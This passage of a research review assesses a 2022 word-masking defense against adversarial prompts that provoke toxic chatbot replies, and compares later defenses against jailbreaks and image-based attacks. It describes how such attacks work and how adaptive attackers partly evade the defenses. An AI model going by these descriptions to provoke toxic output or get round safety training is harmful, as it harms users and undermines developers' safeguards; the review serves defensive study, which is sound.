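The new defense had the highest scores for fluency and relevance. Most of its relevance ratings were moderate or good, while the non sequitur's were poor. Mehrabi and colleagues also report that the non sequitur did worse on coherence. They chart the averages without giving the numbers. Agreement between raters was moderate, about the same as in the attack study, with kappa values from 0.42 to 0.56.

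The relevance result is believable despite the small sample, because the non sequitur is meant to change the subject. The fluency result is odd, because a stock sentence should be at least as fluent as anything DialoGPT writes. Raters may have marked it down because it did not fit the conversation. If so, the three scores partly measure the same thing, and the new defense's lead on fluency adds little evidence beyond its lead on relevance.

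### Whether the masked word caused the toxic reply

The defense is interpretable because it identifies the words it acted on. An operator could log the L1 and L2 tokens and learn which words tend to trigger toxic replies. The log would accurately show what the defender masked, but the claim that a masked word caused the toxic reply depends on attribution scores, which are only estimates.

LERG's estimate is also narrow, because it keeps the earlier words of the reply fixed. In the invented exchange, it measures what made "idiot" likely after "You are an". The message may have had its largest effect earlier, by making the chatbot start with "You are", but the score for "idiot" doesn't include that effect.

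Such choices can change which words rank highest. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions. Excluding the model's own earlier words from the scoring changed about half of the five top-ranked words in the prompt. When the scoring used log-probabilities instead of probabilities, the same change that LERG made to the Shapley calculation, the top five overlapped by only 43%.

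The loop tests its own explanation by masking the suspected word and checking what happens. *ToxiTrace* (2026) describes a similar test for phrases that a toxicity classifier relies on, which masks the phrase and measures how far the toxicity score falls. But the defense generates a new reply instead of checking how likely the old one has become, and Nguyen points out that these two checks measure different things. A clean new reply shows that the masked message can produce a harmless reply, but not that the masked word produced the original insult.

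Masking may also be invalid as a test of which words caused the reply. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines it as valid only if the model saw masked text during training. DialoGPT learned from ordinary Reddit conversations, so its reply may change because a message with a missing word is unfamiliar. Mehrabi and colleagues do not specify whether they deleted the masked token or replaced it, which could affect how unfamiliar the message looks. This matters little for avoiding an insult, since the defender sends the new reply only if Toxic-bert accepts it, but it could mislead anyone who reads the log as an explanation of the original reply.

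Tests on newer models give mixed evidence about how far to trust the scores. Nguyen deleted the top-ranked words first and found that rankings from Integrated Gradients beat random rankings for 91% of the target words. Huang and Chan (2026) found weaker results in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, which compared several methods on a Llama and a Mistral model with about eight billion parameters each. They hid words at random, with the odds set by each word's score, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. When they hid the important words, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.864 and random scores averaged 0.779 on one model, but both averaged 0.499 on the other.

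Most of the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the scored importance, or removed that much in the reverse test. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order. A wrong order would be a particular problem for this defense, which usually masks only the top word.

Checking the result with a second attribution method may not help. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports attribution methods that agreed strongly with one another but poorly with measured causal effects. Those experiments scored features inside a model, not words in a message, so the finding may not apply to this defense.

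The search for the L1 token is less reliable when a reply is toxic without containing toxic words. On a hate speech dataset, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients picked out explicit toxic keywords but often overlooked words whose importance depended on context. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the method's scores were weak and spread over many words when a comment's toxicity was subtle. In such cases, the defense would have no clear L1 token to trace back to the message. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that the defense may fail when no single word makes a reply toxic.

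## Whether the defense works with other classifiers, attackers and models

The 100% figure comes from the same classifier that determines when masking stops, and it covers one small chatbot under automatic attack. Mehrabi and colleagues also scored the replies with other classifiers, attacked the chatbot themselves, and tested the defense on a non-conversational text generator.

### Other toxicity classifiers

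Under all five attacks, Perspective API and the Safety classifier also flagged fewer replies as toxic when the defense was on. The reductions were smaller than with Toxic-bert, and the paper plots them without giving exact numbers.

Mehrabi and colleagues also changed which classifiers the adversary used to select its messages. In every variation, Toxic-bert classified none of the replies as toxic after the defense. This is weak evidence because the defense repeats until Toxic-bert classifies the reply as non-toxic, however the adversary chose its message. The scores from Perspective API and the Safety classifier are better evidence because the defense doesn't use either of them.

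### Attacks by people

The automatic attacks all start from words that a gradient search found, so the defense might work only on messages of that kind. To check, Mehrabi and colleagues chatted with DialoGPT themselves and tried to provoke toxic replies. They succeeded in 10% of cases, and one pass of the defense cut those replies by 70%. One pass had nearly always been enough against the automatic attacks, so messages written by people may be harder to fix by masking a single word.

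Both figures are rough because the paper doesn't report how many conversations or which classifier they are based on. If there were 100 conversations, as in the automatic tests, the defense fixed seven of ten replies, which would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The attackers were the same people who had designed the defense. Mehrabi and colleagues did not test it against attackers like Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers, who improved with practice and succeeded far more often.

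### GPT-2 completing sentences

The non sequitur defense makes sense only in a conversation, but masking can also work on a model that only continues a text. Mehrabi and colleagues tested masking on GPT-2 with 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings that can lead language models to produce toxic language. The prompt served as the adversary's message and GPT-2's continuation as the reply.

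One pass of the defense cut the number of toxic continuations by 81% according to Toxic-bert, 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to the Safety classifier. With this many prompts, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

This is probably partly because the defense rewrites only continuations that Toxic-bert flags. The three percentages follow the order of the classifiers' sensitivity, which is consistent with this. If the Safety classifier flagged 1,000 continuations, and Toxic-bert flagged 300 of these and no others, the defense would rewrite only those 300. Even perfect rewriting would then cut the Safety classifier's count by only 30%.

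This could explain the whole spread. If every rewrite that passed Toxic-bert also passed the other two classifiers, the published percentages would mean that Toxic-bert flagged about 38% of what Perspective API flagged and 28% of what the Safety classifier flagged. But some rewrites may have passed Toxic-bert and still been flagged by the other two, and Mehrabi and colleagues did not separate the two causes.

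An operator who judged the defense by Toxic-bert alone would overestimate how much toxicity it removes. The adversary in these experiments averaged three classifiers' scores to choose its message, and the defender could have required all three to classify a reply as non-toxic before sending it. That would have caught more toxic replies but also rewritten more harmless ones.

The classifier's mistakes also affect the defense. Toxic-bert is part of the Detoxify package, and Hartmann and colleagues note that it was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent, and that it is biased against vulnerable minorities. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective API scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. If Toxic-bert made a similar mistake on a friendly reply, the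 defense could mask the word "gay" in the user's message, and the chatbot could then answer as if the user had never mentioned it. Mehrabi and colleagues did not measure such false alarms.

### What the closure of Perspective API makes uncheckable

The 31% figure depends on the version of Perspective API that was running when Mehrabi and colleagues scored the continuations. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts itself with a later version, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Hartmann and colleagues report that the rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in the toxicity benchmark of HELM, a public comparison of language models.

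Retraining could also change the measured effect of the defense. If a newer version stops flagging borderline continuations, Toxic-bert will probably have flagged a larger share of those it still flags. The defense would then seem to remove a larger percentage of toxic text, even though it had not changed.

The toxicity threshold of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary. Jigsaw normalized the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real conversation, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of readers would object. Some other studies set the threshold at 0.7.

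After the service closes, researchers could still rerun the GPT-2 experiment and recompute the other two percentages, because GPT-2, Toxic-bert and the Safety classifier can all be downloaded. Nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to recompute the 31%. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective API scores, collected between May and August 2026, for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive covers RealToxicityPrompts but not the text that GPT-2 and DialoGPT generated in the 2022 experiments. It is mainly useful for checking how closely a replacement classifier matches Perspective API on the same texts.

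They would use the archived scores only for historical comparison. For new experiments, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside human labels. No existing classifier meets their standards for both reproducibility and a clear definition of what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective API did.

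### Insults without a toxic word, and closed models

A sentence can be insulting as a whole without containing a toxic word. Suppose a user mentions the neighborhood she grew up in, and the chatbot replies, "You speak so well for someone from there." Toxic-bert would probably classify the reply as non-toxic, so the defense would never start. Even if Toxic-bert flagged it, the search would have to pick out "there" to trace the insult back to the neighborhood's name, and nothing about "there" looks toxic.

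Mehrabi and colleagues concede that the defense may also work less well when a model's internals are closed. They suggest taking the attributions from an open model as a proxy. As evidence, they point to their transfer results, in which Toxic-bert guided the masking and toxicity still fell as measured by Perspective API, a closed classifier. But those results concern only the classifier, and the researchers did not test whether attributions from one dialogue model can explain another's replies.

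The defense needs gradients only from the toxicity classifier, and a defender can choose an open one. LERG, the method that traces a toxic word back to the message, needs the dialogue model's probabilities for the words of its reply as the message changes. A company that runs its own chatbot has these probabilities, but one that rents a model over the internet may see only the finished text and would need a proxy.

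A proxy trained on different text could pick the wrong word to mask. Toxic-bert would still reject a toxic new reply, but the loop would then mask more of the message, and the final reply would be less relevant to what the user had said.

### Weakening the influential words in a jailbreak

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get around that training with jailbreaks, messages worded to make the model comply. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) uses a similar defense against jailbreaks, though the harm is different from an insult. It finds the tokens in a message that do most to make the model comply and weakens them before the model answers.

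Their starting point is that successful jailbreaks often make a model begin with an agreeable phrase. They therefore take a fixed sentence y, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and compute how strongly each token's embedding xᵢ affects its probability:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P_\theta(y \mid x_{1:n}) \right\rVert_2$$

Here x with the subscript 1:n stands for the embeddings of all n tokens in the message. A high value means that a small change to the token's embedding would have a relatively large effect on how likely the model is to agree. The method multiplies the embeddings of the most influential quarter of the tokens by a number β between 0 and 1, and the model answers the altered message. With 40 tokens and a β of 0.3, for example, it shrinks ten embeddings to 30% of their size. Setting β to 0 would erase those embeddings, which Hu and colleagues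 avoid because earlier work found that deleting tokens makes answers to harmless questions worse.

The method was tested on 100 harmful instructions, each rewritten by six kinds of jailbreak. A safety classifier separate from the defense judged the answers. On Vicuna, an open model with seven billion parameters, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 73.0% to 14.2%. The best competing defense that kept the model about as useful lowered the rate to 24.3%. On Llama 2, which is harder to jailbreak, all the defenses brought the success rate close to zero.

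Hu and colleagues also tried shrinking randomly chosen tokens, a comparison missing from the 2022 paper. This stopped fewer attacks than choosing them by rank, so the ranking contributes to the result. When they gave an attacker full knowledge of the defense, the attack's success rate on Vicuna rose by only about ten percentage points.

Token Highlighter needs only one extra forward and backward pass through the model, whereas LERG needs many runs for each explanation. But Token Highlighter alters every message, including harmless ones, where it tends to pick out words such as "how" and "please". This lowered the quality of the model's answers in a test that combined it with Self Reminder, an instruction telling the model to behave responsibly. The test measured quality by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on ordinary questions.

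| Defense on Vicuna | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self Reminder alone | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| with Token Highlighter, β = 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| with Token Highlighter, β = 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| with Token Highlighter, β = 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
| with Token Highlighter, β = 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

The same researchers retested Token Highlighter on four newer models with seven to nine billion parameters in *Attention Slipping* (2025). They used only jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so the success rate without a defense was 100%. Token Highlighter cut it to 48% on average, ranging from 25% on Gemma 2 to 76% on Mistral, and the average win rate barely changed. The researchers had tuned Token Highlighter to stop about as many attacks as their newer method, so a stronger setting might have stopped more attacks but reduced quality more. Token Highlighter also needs extra memory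 for the gradients.

### Blanking the influential parts of an image

Models that accept pictures also turn images into tokens, and an attacker can alter the pixels to make the model do what the attacker wants instead of what the user wants. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, first checked whether such an attack depends on the whole image. They blanked a short run of image tokens, moved the gap along, and recorded whether the attack still worked. The attack usually still worked, but blanking certain short runs made it fail. Mehrabi and colleagues assumed that a text attack depends mostly on a few tokens, and this result supports the same assumption for images.

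Their defense, Gradient Token Masking, sets the most influential 5% of image tokens to zero. It does not rank them by their effect on the first word of the answer, because an attacker can aim for an answer that begins just as a normal one would. It uses the size of the model's internal state h₁ just before that word:

$$s_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert \mathbf{h}_1 \rVert_2 \right\rVert_2$$

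The score sⱼ is high when changing the embedding eⱼ of image token j would strongly change the size of that state. On three models, the defense cut the average success rate of one family of attacks from 90.5–99.6% to 0–1.6%. The average time per answer rose only from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

The main text reports that the defense causes almost no loss of accuracy on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, but an appendix shows a fall from 62.3 to 56.8 on one of the models. Attackers who knew how the defense worked succeeded in up to 31.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for ordinary attacks under the same conditions. Masking can only remove content in the part of the input it covers, and the defense was weaker against some attacks that changed both the text and the image. One of these still succeeded 24.6% of the time.

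All three designs find the input tokens with the most influence on the output, weaken or remove them, and have the model answer the altered input. Only the 2022 defense waits for a first reply before doing so. Neither of the newer papers cites Mehrabi and colleagues, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. They differ in several ways:

| | 2022 defense | Token Highlighter | Gradient Token Masking |
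|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | when Toxic-bert flags a reply | on every message | on every image |
| What it traces | the most toxic word in the reply | a fixed sentence of agreement | the model's internal state before its first word |
| What it changes | one token, then more if needed | a quarter of the tokens | 5% of the image tokens |
| Extra computation | many runs per flagged reply | one pass forward and backward | one partial pass forward and backward |

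The newer results show that the general approach can protect larger, safety-trained models, but not that it prevents insults. Token Highlighter's fixed sentence would be a poor target for preventing insults, because a chatbot can insult someone without first agreeing to help. A version for toxic replies would need a toxic target, such as the drafted reply that the 2022 defense uses.

### Toxic replies from newer assistants

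How much the defense would help a current assistant depends on how often the assistant gives toxic replies without it. *ShareChat* (2025) applied Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service to real conversations on five chatbot platforms. Between 3.0% and 5.8% of conversations contained a toxic reply, depending on the classifier, and between 6.8% and 9.7% contained a toxic message from the user. The share of individual replies that are toxic is probably lower, because a conversation counts as toxic if it contains even one such reply. Users may also have asked for some of the flagged text, such as lines for a villain in a story.

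On four of the five platforms, OpenAI's service flagged more conversations for the chatbot's replies than Detoxify did, while Detoxify flagged more for the users' messages. *ShareChat* suggests that each classifier suits a different style of writing. If so, a masking loop that uses Toxic-bert might miss toxic replies written in an assistant's style.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that toxic prompts were still highly likely to produce toxic text in every model tested, though some fine-tuned models did better. Non-toxic prompts mostly produced non-toxic text.

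*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) scores 26 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for undesirable conduct in general. It includes 229 conversations that began harmlessly and went wrong only in a later turn. A defense that masks words only in the latest message could miss the cause of these failures.

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhang, Ma and colleagues reran the 2022 attack or defense, so these measurements don't show how well UTSC-1 or the masking loop would work on a current assistant. The loop would also have to process requests that DialoGPT, which only made conversation, was not built to handle. For example, if a user asks what a foreign insult means, a correct answer may have to contain a toxic word, and masking the insult in the question would leave the assistant with nothing to translate.
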